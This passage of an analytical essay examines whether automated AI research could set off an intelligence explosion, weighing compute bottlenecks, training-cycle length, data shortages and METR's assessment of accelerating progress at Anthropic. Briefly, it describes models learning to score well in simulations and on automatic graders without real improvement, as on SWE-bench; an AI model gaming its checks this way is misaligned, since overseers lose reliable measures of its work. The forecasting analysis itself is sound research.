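Davidson's broadest objection is to using economists' estimates at all. They come from industries where labour per unit of capital varied only about twofold, whereas an explosion would increase AI labour by many powers of ten. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because businesses gradually find methods that suit their new mix of labour and capital. AIs doing research might reorganize their work in days. These are good reasons to distrust the low estimates, but they don't show that a high one is correct. Davidson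 bases his own range for ρ mainly on his judgement that a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 is somewhat implausible, which he formed partly through conversations with AI researchers.

He also argues that AI needs only one low-compute route to rapid progress, such as better software around the model or better training data. But the gains from a single route can run out. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of two necessary processes that each take half of the compute. If AI improves only one, overall efficiency can at most double.

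Davidson tentatively puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10–40%, after accounting for compute bottlenecks. He means a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware, which is more than six years of software progress at a sixfold annual rate. The chance of a smaller burst would be higher.

### Progress that depends on growing scale

A fixed stock of chips could also limit how useful the discoveries are. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain by training small models, with up to 29 million parameters, and extrapolating to the much larger training runs of 2023.

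Nearly all of the gain came from two changes that help more at larger scale. Switching from LSTMs to transformers gave a 352-fold gain, and a better balance between model size and the amount of data gave another 3.7-fold. All other changes together gave about 2.6-fold. For a training run of 10¹⁶ operations, the estimated total gain was only about 20-fold, less than the 32-fold hardware improvement from ten years of Moore's law.

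The extrapolation covers several powers of ten, so the exact numbers could be far off. Even if the true difference in how LSTMs and transformers scale is 25% larger or smaller than measured, the two changes still account for most of the explained gain on a logarithmic scale. But the analysis includes no innovations after 2023.

If this pattern continues, a fixed stock of chips would make breakthroughs harder to find as well as less useful. An idea that helps only in large training runs can look worthless in a small one, so a million AI researchers with little compute each might discard an idea as important as the transformer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses a model in which algorithmic progress depends on investment in compute. This assumption rules out a software-only explosion, so the model's result is not independent evidence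 against one.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a more hopeful explanation. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large training runs because they expected the runs to keep growing. With a fixed amount of compute, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. Past data can't show whether this is right, because AI companies have never had to make progress for long without more compute.

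Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, according to Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Frontier training runs in 2025 used roughly 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations, by Barnett's figures. So a good deal of progress in 2026 did not need much larger training runs, which is evidence against an extreme dependence on scale. But Anthropic may have needed more compute for experiments to make this progress, and Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

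### Why more chips don't by themselves cause an explosion

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. If efficiency also improves sixfold a year, effective compute grows about twentyfold a year. That is extremely fast, but the rate is constant, and an explosion requires it to rise. Steady growth in chips adds a constant amount to the growth rate, so it does not make the rate rise over time.

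More chips allow more experiments, and doubling compute doubles the maximum pace of research. But if σ is below one and AI labour is already abundant, research effort grows only as fast as compute. In Jones's equation, the growth rate of efficiency settles at *r* times the growth rate of compute. With an *r* of 1.2 and compute growing 3.3-fold a year, efficiency would improve about 4.2-fold a year, which is within the range of estimates for today. So automation would bring a burst of progress, followed by something like the present pace. Compute could make progress explosive only if its growth kept accelerating, which would require chip production and power supply to expand ever faster.

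### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers random compute budgets and measuring how much each group discovers. Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well. Since that would be expensive, they suggest using AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

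The survey would be cheap but would reveal little about σ. In Davidson's example, doubling the staff raises the pace 1.41-fold if ρ is 0 and 1.40-fold if it is −0.2, a difference too small for any manager to notice. A hundredfold increase in labour would raise the pace tenfold if ρ is 0, sixfold if it is −0.2 and fourfold if it is −0.4. A company could test this by giving some teams a hundred times as many AI agents but no more chips for their experiments. The agents would have to be good researchers, or the results would mostly reflect their poor judgement.

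A second experiment would test whether improvements that researchers find with small budgets still work in the largest training runs. Only a few companies have enough chips to run this experiment. They could also publish how large the experiments behind their past improvements were, and how much they spend each year on staff, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* reports how the company divides its compute. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, infers from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI has at least doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic. But METR's assessment leaves out most of the evidence that METR found most informative, which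 Anthropic redacted because it could help competitors.

Limiting compute for research would also test how tight a bottleneck compute is. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies move most of their compute from improving capabilities to serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap on the share for capabilities, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. If companies adopted the cap and progress slowed much more than this estimate implies, that would suggest compute is a tighter bottleneck than Larsen and Dean assume.

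## Training time, data and the length of each cycle

A better algorithm speeds up AI research only once it is part of the AI that does the research, and getting it there takes time. Researchers first test the idea in experiments at various scales, as Denain and Wu describe. They also generate synthetic data, which is training material that AI produces. Then they train the new model, which can take three months or more. After that, the company tests the model and uses it for the next round of research.

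Some of these steps overlap, since researchers can look for the next improvement while the current model trains. Epoch AI often finds a gap of weeks or months between the end of training and a model's announcement, but this need not delay the loop, because a company can use the model internally before releasing it. Between August 2025 and June 2026, eight models set new records on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities, about one every six weeks, and six of them came from OpenAI. If each training run took three months, OpenAI could have kept up that pace only by overlapping the runs or by improving models without retraining them.

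Epoch AI found in 2025 that the training time of leading language models had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expected this growth to stop around 2027, when runs would last about nine months, because a longer run would produce a worse model than one that started later with better chips and algorithms. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) had put the limit at 14 to 15 months.

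The limit gets shorter as progress speeds up. Suppose a run must keep the chips and algorithms it started with, while those available to new runs improve at a combined continuous rate *g* per year. A run of *D* years that ends on a given date then has effective compute proportional to *D*e^(−*gD*), which is greatest when *D* is 1/*g*. Epoch AI assumed that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware 1.35-fold, which makes *g* about 1.4 and the best length 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about one month, so today's training times are a poor guide to those during an intelligence explosion.

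### Growth without a singularity

Ord's analysis, from August 2026, shows how much depends on the time one round takes, which he calls the generation time. He starts with models in which AI improves continuously, as it does in Jones's equation. If d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), a small gain d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). The time needed to rise from a starting level *A*₀ to infinity is therefore

∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity.

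If this integral is finite, *A* reaches infinity on a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. If the integral is infinite, *A* can grow extremely fast but remains finite at every date.

| d*A*/d*t* | How *A* grows | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | In a straight line | No |
| √*A* | Like *t*² | No |
| *A* | Exponentially | No |
| *A* log *A* | Double exponentially | No |
| *A* (log *A*)² | Faster than any hyperbola | Yes |
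| *A*² | Like a hyperbola | Yes |

When d*A*/d*t* is *A* log *A*, the integral up to a level *A* grows like log log *A*, which is only about 5.4 when *A* is 10¹⁰⁰ but increases without limit. There is therefore no singularity, though growth can still be very fast. If *A* starts at 2 and time is in years, *A* reaches about 7 after one year, 170 after two, a million after three and 3 × 10¹⁶ after four.

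An AI workforce might grow this way if each researcher's contribution rose with the logarithm of the total number of researchers, because they learned a little from one another. Ord considers this possible but unlikely, since any duplication of work or growing difficulty of research could easily slow growth below this rate. In continuous models, only a narrow range of equations produces faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity, but the range is no longer narrow once a model includes the time between improvements.

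### Why the rounds must get shorter

If every round takes three months, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. So no gain per round, however large, can produce a singularity. The table compares three-month rounds that each square *A* with rounds that each add only 1 but take half as long as the round before.

| Rounds completed | Three-month rounds: months passed | *A*, squared each round | Halving rounds: months passed | *A*, plus 1 each round |
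|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 6 | 16 | 4.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 | 65,536 | 5.6 | 6 |
| 8 | 24 | About 10⁷⁷ | 5.98 | 10 |
| 20 | 60 | Over 300,000 digits long | 5.99999 | 22 |

The halving rounds produce a singularity at six months because infinitely many of them fit into that time. Ord proves that a singularity requires both that the generation times add up to a finite total and that the gains add up to infinity. Generation times can approach zero and still fail the first condition. For example, rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ years, and so on, keep getting shorter, but their total grows without limit.

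However, whether growth has a singularity is a poor guide to how much it would matter. When each round takes half as long as the last, the twentieth would have to finish in about 15 seconds, and *A* would only have risen from 2 to 22 by then. The three-month rounds produce no singularity, but they increase *A* more than 30,000-fold in the first year. Ord warns that a constant tenfold speed-up, with no singularity or further acceleration, would bring a decade of progress every year.

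He thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. If they reach a minimum and each round still improves AI by the same percentage, growth speeds up while the rounds shorten, then becomes exponential at a much higher rate. For example, if each round brings a 50% gain and the rounds shrink from a year to a month, growth rises from 1.5-fold a year to 130-fold a year and stays there until AI approaches some other limit. That would easily compress years of progress into months.

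The earlier calculations, in which infinitely many doublings fit into 17 or 45 months, assume that every gain feeds back at once, which a minimum generation time would prevent. Doubling times can also shrink without the rounds getting shorter. In the squaring example, the average doubling time falls from three months in the first round to 11 days in the fourth, though every round takes three months. Ord therefore suggests that leading companies might have to report their generation times separately. He told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that recursive self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, though he did not rule it out.

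### How short a round can get

The most direct way to shorten a cycle is to keep the same underlying model and repeat only the later stages of training. More efficient algorithms also help, because a model can reach a given level of ability with less training. Chan and colleagues mention both possibilities but say it is unclear how much they can shorten a cycle.

An AI can already rewrite its scaffold (the software that gives the model tools and organizes its work) in seconds, but Ord expects this feedback loop to run out of improvements quickly if the model itself stays the same. Improving the main training process takes months, and developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips can take decades. The fastest loops therefore determine the rate of progress only briefly, because each improves only a small part of the system.

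Adding researchers doesn't remove the wait for experiments to finish. Some calculations in training need the results of earlier ones, so more chips let a company run more experiments at once without necessarily finishing any of them sooner. Trammell argues that shortening each experiment requires technological advances, such as faster chips.

Better tools can also let more researchers work usefully at the same time, for instance by coordinating large teams of agents. In Trammell's model, the outcome depends on how quickly such tools improve. If they keep up with the growing AI workforce, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than technology in general, an explosion happens later. If they improve more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

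AIs that do research should be easier to coordinate than human researchers, because they can share code and records without years of training. But Lambert observed that similar models tend to have similar ideas. Trammell says that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

### Retraining from scratch

In Forethought's rough research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson concludes that needing a complete training run for every new generation would slow the acceleration of AI progress but not stop it.

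Suppose algorithmic efficiency has to double five times before AI can do research twice as fast. For the whole round to take half as long, training must also take half as long. One more doubling of efficiency achieves this if the company uses it to train an equally capable model with half the compute, instead of a better model with the same compute. The round becomes twice as fast after six doublings instead of five, a delay of about 20%. Retraining matters more in extreme scenarios, such as one where a single doubling of efficiency is enough to double the speed of research, because it would then raise the number of doublings needed from one to two.

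The delay is longer if full automation arrives suddenly, before companies have shortened their training runs. Davidson simulated a company whose AI has just become able to do all its research and whose software is improving about ten times as fast as today's. The company uses half its compute to find better algorithms and half to retrain the AI continuously. The table shows how many months the simulated AI's capabilities take to reach infinity.

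| Efficiency doublings needed to double the pace of research | Without retraining | With retraining, after a 30-day run | With retraining, after a 100-day run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

The comparison between columns is more useful than the dates. The simulation retrains AI continuously, so it has no minimum generation time. If it had one, it would never reach infinity. It also leaves out improvements made after the main training run, which could speed up progress. But Davidson assumes that companies can split training across enough chips to make it as short as needed. If they can't, he says, retraining could slow an explosion much more.

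### The shortage of text

Training a new model also requires data. According to JLW Newsletter's *AI Forecasting*, Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimate that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of good-quality text and that AI developers will use it up between 2026 and 2032. Chan and colleagues cite the same research as showing that internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of AI progress after 2028.

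Developers have responded by letting models learn from their own attempts. A model tries a mathematics problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the model more likely to use the methods that worked. Developers can also have AI write new problems and solutions, keep the ones that pass the checks, and train later models on them. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that this works because checking an answer is easier than finding it. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, without any human games to copy.

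Code suits this method because a computer can run a program and check whether it passes its tests. In mathematics, software can check a proof line by line. Some AI research is similar, since an agent can change a training program and measure whether it runs faster. But finding out whether a research direction was worth pursuing can take months, so nobody can run that test millions of times.

Feedback from the physical world is often slower still. A drug meant to slow ageing might need a 60-year trial, and a company testing a new business strategy has to wait for customers to react. A teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, but self-driving cars have taken decades, even though they also learn partly from simulated practice. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in a case study cited by Transformer, attribute this to safety and practical constraints that limit how quickly each version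 can learn.

Even practice on a computer often requires human experts to set it up. AI companies buy reinforcement learning environments, which are simulated workplaces or games where a model earns rewards for doing a task well. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds them, told the publication Transformer that the shortage of experts is a severe constraint. For example, to teach models to resist hidden malicious instructions, his company needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems, and there aren't many of them. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data.

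### The case that data will slow the process

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating AI research won't quickly lead to AI that is superhuman at everything, because AI becomes good at what it can practise and AI companies lack the data to let it practise most things. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

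The internet has plenty of writing about how to run a company or win an election, but few records of the thousands of decisions people made while doing so. Reed compares training on such writing to teaching AlphaZero with chess commentary instead of games. Software is unusual because the code on the internet is the product of the work. For many other jobs, he says, the necessary data don't exist, so even an AI that needed a thousandth as much data would have nothing to learn from.

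Reed also doubts that simulations can fill the gap. An AI company can't check a simulation of a job that it doesn't understand, and its models may learn to do well in the simulation without getting better at the job. This already happens in programming, where maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on SWE-bench, a coding test. Some information, such as what customers will buy once they have seen a product, also doesn't exist until people act, so no amount of computing can supply it beforehand. Reed concludes that AI companies will have to deploy their systems throughout the economy and learn from the results, which is slow and expensive.

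This argument is mainly about the rest of the economy, so it could be correct even if AI research accelerated enormously. But Reed told Transformer that a lack of data would slow the feedback loop too. Much of what AI researchers and chip makers know is in their heads, including how to choose experiments and run huge computing clusters. Reed thinks that even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and described what they were doing, it would take months to collect enough data, and the first attempt to train on it would fail.

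### Learning from less data

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) replies that AI could first discover a much better way of learning. A model that has learned chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method works for both games. Likewise, researchers developed the transformer for text, but it also works for images, sound and robots. If automated researchers found a method that needed no more examples than a person does, AI could learn most jobs fairly quickly. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide over 300 years of experience.

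Reed asks how AI researchers could recognize a general learning method that needs as little data as a person does without a wide range of real problems to test it on. Forethought suggests developing the method on some digital tasks and testing it on very different ones, such as computer games, accounting software and government IT systems, along with a few real-world tasks. Human evolution provides some support for this approach, since people learn physics with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. But nobody has yet built such a method, so Forethought's reply depends on a future discovery.

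Collecting the data could also take longer than four months, because many companies would refuse to hand over information that gives them an advantage. Forethought thinks AI companies could offer these companies a high price for their data, or a private model that their competitors can't use. It guesses that in competitive industries, AI would learn to automate most work within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

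The feedback loop itself needs less outside data, because AI companies can watch AI research as it happens and test their models on it. Forethought argues that the amount of data isn't a serious constraint, because better algorithms achieve the same results with less data and researchers can reuse data across experiments.

Improving the quality of the data is harder. Until now, developers have done it by filtering out bad text and paying experts to demonstrate their skills. Once AI is better than those experts, it has to produce better examples than any human can. It can do this by thinking for longer or setting itself harder problems whose answers it can still check, but both take more work and compute.

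New discoveries could also make AI worse at research for a while. Today's models understand the transformer well because people have written millions of explanations of it and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such material will exist yet. A few papers by the AI won't be enough as long as models still need many examples to learn a new idea. Forethought calls the resulting slowdown a "paradigm tax". Companies could address it by generating many examples or by developing models that learn from fewer.

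Forethought would be surprised if these problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It argues that they would slow every step by about the same proportion, so progress would still accelerate. For example, if steps of 8, 4 and 2 months each took 50% longer, they would become 12, 6 and 3 months. Forethought does think a lack of data might significantly delay the full automation of AI research, before the explosion begins.

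But the proportion might change. If better data became harder to produce with each generation, the same steps might take 12, 10 and 10 months, and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought acknowledges that better data may account for a large part of the measured gains in algorithmic efficiency. If those gains came mainly from collecting what human experts already knew, the historical estimates of *r* are too high for AI that has no human experts left to learn from.

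## What measurements inside AI companies show

AI companies have much better data on their own research than outsiders, who rely on papers, staff counts and chip prices. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic invited METR, which takes no payment for such work, to examine some of its data. Over eleven weeks from August to October 2026, METR staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied records of training compute, staffing and AI use. They also saw benchmark scores for unreleased models but did not try the models.

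Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks, where someone can clearly grade the result, about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

The public evidence comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into a single score. Anthropic keeps its own version. The table shows how much faster scores have risen since the trend changed, under different methods of analysis.

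| Analysis | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis, with the change in October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5–2.8) |
| METR's alternative assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 times |
| METR's analysis including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| A one-time jump at Claude Mythos, plus a steeper trend | 1.63 times |
| Anthropic's earlier data, with the change at Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.86 times |
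| Anthropic's earlier data, with the change at Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.28 times |

The 95% interval understates the uncertainty in the main estimate. Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, and that most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

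The last two rows come from *Over eight months of progress in two*, which discusses scores that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview. Moving the start of the acceleration by one model more than doubles the estimate, because so few models came after that point. METR had more models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made it hard to argue that Mythos was just a one-time jump. However, a jump followed by a more modest acceleration still fits the data. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph this way and got the 1.63 in the table.

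METR says it also relied on evidence it could not publish. Bot Mutiny lists the main redactions as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. These figures would help most in estimating *r* or the effect of scarce compute. But METR writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it.

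### What caused the acceleration

METR guesses that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the overall pace doubled, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

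In a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an explanation that doesn't involve AI doing research. OpenAI's progress on the public index also became about twice as fast, but this happened in 2024, when AI agents were too weak to have caused it. That year, OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which rely on large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's trend didn't change until late 2025, so the company may have got the same benefit a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* supports part of this account. It found that progress had accelerated on three of four public measures, apparently because of reasoning models, which have been improving two to three times as fast as other models.

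This explanation is consistent with METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025. It is harder to explain why progress was still fast a year later, but the gains from a new training method may last that long. As nostalgebraist points out, OpenAI's trend stayed steep after 2024. So a year of fast progress isn't good evidence that AI helped, and the case for the 80% depends on evidence that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

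Karthik Tadepalli objects that METR left out growth in compute for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more compute, and that accounting for this brings AI's share below 50%. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

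Doubling the pace of software progress takes 3.5 times as much labour if compute grows no faster than before, but only twice as much if compute is also twice what it would otherwise have been. This argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, and the company's spending records could easily confirm or refute it. Even if Tadepalli is right, some of that compute would be indirectly due to AI, because AI made it worth buying.

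### Code, autonomy and surveys

As described earlier, AI writes most of Anthropic's approved code, and by August 2026 it was doing about a quarter of the company's R&D work with only high-level supervision. But if researchers handed 26% of their work to AI and the rest took as long as before, they would finish only 1.35 times as fast. Bot Mutiny reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though staff saw "signs of life".

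Code output has risen even more. Anthropic says its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though it adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every standard economic model he tried implies that Anthropic's researchers have become more than twice as productive overall. Some of his colleagues disagree. The assumption about quality is the weak point, because people will write code for less important purposes when it takes almost no effort.

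Anthropic has also measured judgement, by testing whether Claude or a human researcher made the better decision at points in a research project. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude models from 2025 won half the time and that Mythos Preview won 64% of the time in April 2026.

Researchers' estimates of how much AI raises their productivity have risen quickly. Technical workers in a METR survey thought AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive in early 2026. Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times for Mythos Preview and about 12 times for the best internal model in October. The estimate of 12 comes from informal emoji polls on Slack, and METR treats it as very loose evidence.

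There are good reasons to distrust such survey answers. METR (2026) considers surveys useful but flawed, mainly because people struggle to answer complicated questions about quantities. Its randomized trial in early 2025 found that AI made experienced open-source developers 19% slower, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%. METR (2026) thinks developers probably gained more from AI by early 2026, but its follow-up trial couldn't measure how much. METR had cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and could not reliably record time for people who ran several agents at once.

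In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited a staff survey as evidence that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found that the survey provided little support for it, because the sample was too small, the questions were too coarse, and their wording could influence the answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". And by asking about full automation, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it replaced the researchers.

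By August, Anthropic had acknowledged in its public Risk Report that progress had sped up significantly, but said its pace had not yet doubled. METR read the private version of the report and calculated from one of its indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast. Anthropic's safety policy treats a doubling as a warning threshold, and METR considers it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's July models had already crossed it.

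### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning runs as follows:

1. AI has made overall progress about twice as fast.
2. Progress comes from better software and more training compute. Training compute has not sped up, so software progress must be about two to three times as fast.
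3. Software progress depends equally on labour and compute for experiments. With no extra compute, labour must therefore rise by the square of that figure, or four to nine times.
4. Faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes still more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Cotra uses "ten times" to mean that each researcher would get ten days of work done in a day. This differs from having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate one another's work.

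How much faster software must improve depends on its share of earlier progress. If that share was *s*, software must improve 1 + 1/*s* times as fast to double the overall pace on its own. That is 3 times as fast if *s* is one half and 2.25 times if *s* is 80%. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capabilities. If so, the lower end of Cotra's range is more likely, and the required increase in labour is closer to fivefold than ninefold.

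The assumption about labour and compute matters more. The table shows how much labour has to rise under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Software progress 2 times as fast | Software progress 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights (Cotra) | 4 | 9 |
| Labour has a weight of 0.55 | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Labour has a weight of one third | 8 | 27 |
| Equal weights, but σ is 0.71 | 5.2 | 22 |

If σ were 0.5, adding labour alone could at most double the pace, so the data would be almost impossible to explain without additional compute.

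Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find is a rough guess, and on her other assumptions it may be too small. Suppose algorithmic efficiency used to triple every year, *r* is 1.2, and software has been improving 2.5 times as fast for six months. Keeping up that pace would then take about 25 times as much labour, up from 6 times at the start.

Cotra's starting point is the weakest part of her argument, because a small change to it greatly changes the result. If we start from METR's estimate of 1.4 for all developers and assume that AI caused half of the acceleration, that software accounted for 60% of earlier progress, and that labour has a weight of 0.55, researchers would need to be only about 1.7 times as productive. Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to the twelvefold gain in the Slack polls. But the polls are too unreliable to be strong evidence for it, and people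 who feel twelve times faster at their own tasks may still have to wait for the same training runs.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Cotra also warns that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cunningham and colleagues had tried to calculate in September whether it would compound. In their model, the strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities along it, meaning the percentage by which each quantity rises when the one before it rises by 1%. Progress sustains its own acceleration if

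(returns to research effort) × (effect of AI capabilities on research effort) × (effect of algorithmic efficiency on capabilities) > 1.

They set the returns to research effort at 1, because efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They measure capabilities with the ECI and estimate the last term at 6.5, which means that a 1% gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. The product therefore exceeds one only if each additional point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive to reach that threshold.

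To estimate the actual gain, they compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. At that time, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. If the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff later reported is correct, productivity rose by about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. On that estimate, the loop has a strength of about 0.6, too weak to sustain itself.

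Cunningham and colleagues call this a rough calculation, and it could be wrong in either direction. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. The gain also applies only to people's work, not to research as a whole. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, four times the labour only doubles research effort. That implies a gain of about 4% per point and a loop strength of about 0.3.

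But the 15% threshold may be too high. If efficiency improves sixfold a year while research effort triples, *r* is about 1.6 and the threshold falls to about 9%, about equal to the estimate. With tenfold improvement, it falls to 7%. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the compute used to train Claude models have typically been too high. If Anthropic reached the same capabilities with less compute than outsiders assumed, its efficiency may have improved faster than they thought.

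Cunningham and colleagues expect the productivity gain per point to have risen, since better models can do more of a researcher's job. The latest polls don't clearly confirm this. Reported productivity rose from 4 times to 12 times between April and October 2026. In METR's main analysis, models gain about 29 points a year, or about 15 in those six months, so reported productivity rose by about 8% per point. It tripled largely because the models improved so quickly.

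### How progress can double without running away

A loop that can't sustain itself can still greatly speed up progress. Suppose new hires and chips bring 100 units of progress. With a loop strength of 0.6, the better AI that results adds another 60 units, those add 36, and so on, for a total of 250. As long as outside inputs keep growing at a steady rate, a loop of constant strength *k* below 1 eventually makes progress 1/(1 − *k*) times as fast as it would be without the loop, so a strength of 0.5 doubles the pace. At a strength of 1.1, the additions would be 110, 121, 133 and so on, and progress would keep accelerating even if the company stopped hiring and buying chips.

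METR's central estimates, a doubled pace with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, correspond to a loop strength of about 0.45. This is reasonably close to Cunningham and colleagues' 0.6, given that the full effect takes time to build up, so both can be right.

In *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), Tom Davidson makes a similar distinction. He concludes that full automation of AI R&D is much closer than he had thought, but only moderately raises his estimate of the chance that progress will keep accelerating afterwards. AI improved research labour by more than he expected. It also doubled the pace of progress without running into a shortage of compute, which he thinks rules out the strictest theories of bottlenecks. But he always thought compute was more likely to become a bottleneck later, and METR's findings give him little evidence about that. His argument also assumes that growth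 in compute didn't speed up, which Tadepalli disputes.

### Naam's sceptical case

The technologist Ramez Naam thinks the loop is far weaker than this, and estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself (*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, 2026). He expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, but says that measured progress shows no sign of runaway acceleration and that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources.

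Naam's estimate implies a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2, which would make steady progress only 11% to 25% faster. METR's central estimate is well above that. Naam's figure fits the data only on a much more sceptical reading, such as a 1.4-fold acceleration with half of it due to AI, so that AI contributes about 20%. Nobody outside Anthropic and METR can rule that reading out. But Naam published in September, before METR had reported the scores of unreleased models. His claim that there was no visible acceleration now looks weaker than his claim that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

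*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), written after METR's assessment, compares benchmark time horizons with figures on AI use at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's. This is strong evidence that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do in real research. METR likewise limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks.

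Multiplying a horizon by 33 takes about five doublings, or 15 to 22 months at the rates METR has measured, so a gap of that size doesn't by itself mean that progress is slow. It matters more that Naam found OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predicted. If real research ability keeps growing more slowly than benchmark scores, the loop is weaker than any calculation based on the ECI implies. However, this record covers only four months at OpenAI and doesn't include Anthropic, where METR found the acceleration.

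### Signs that a speed-up is compounding

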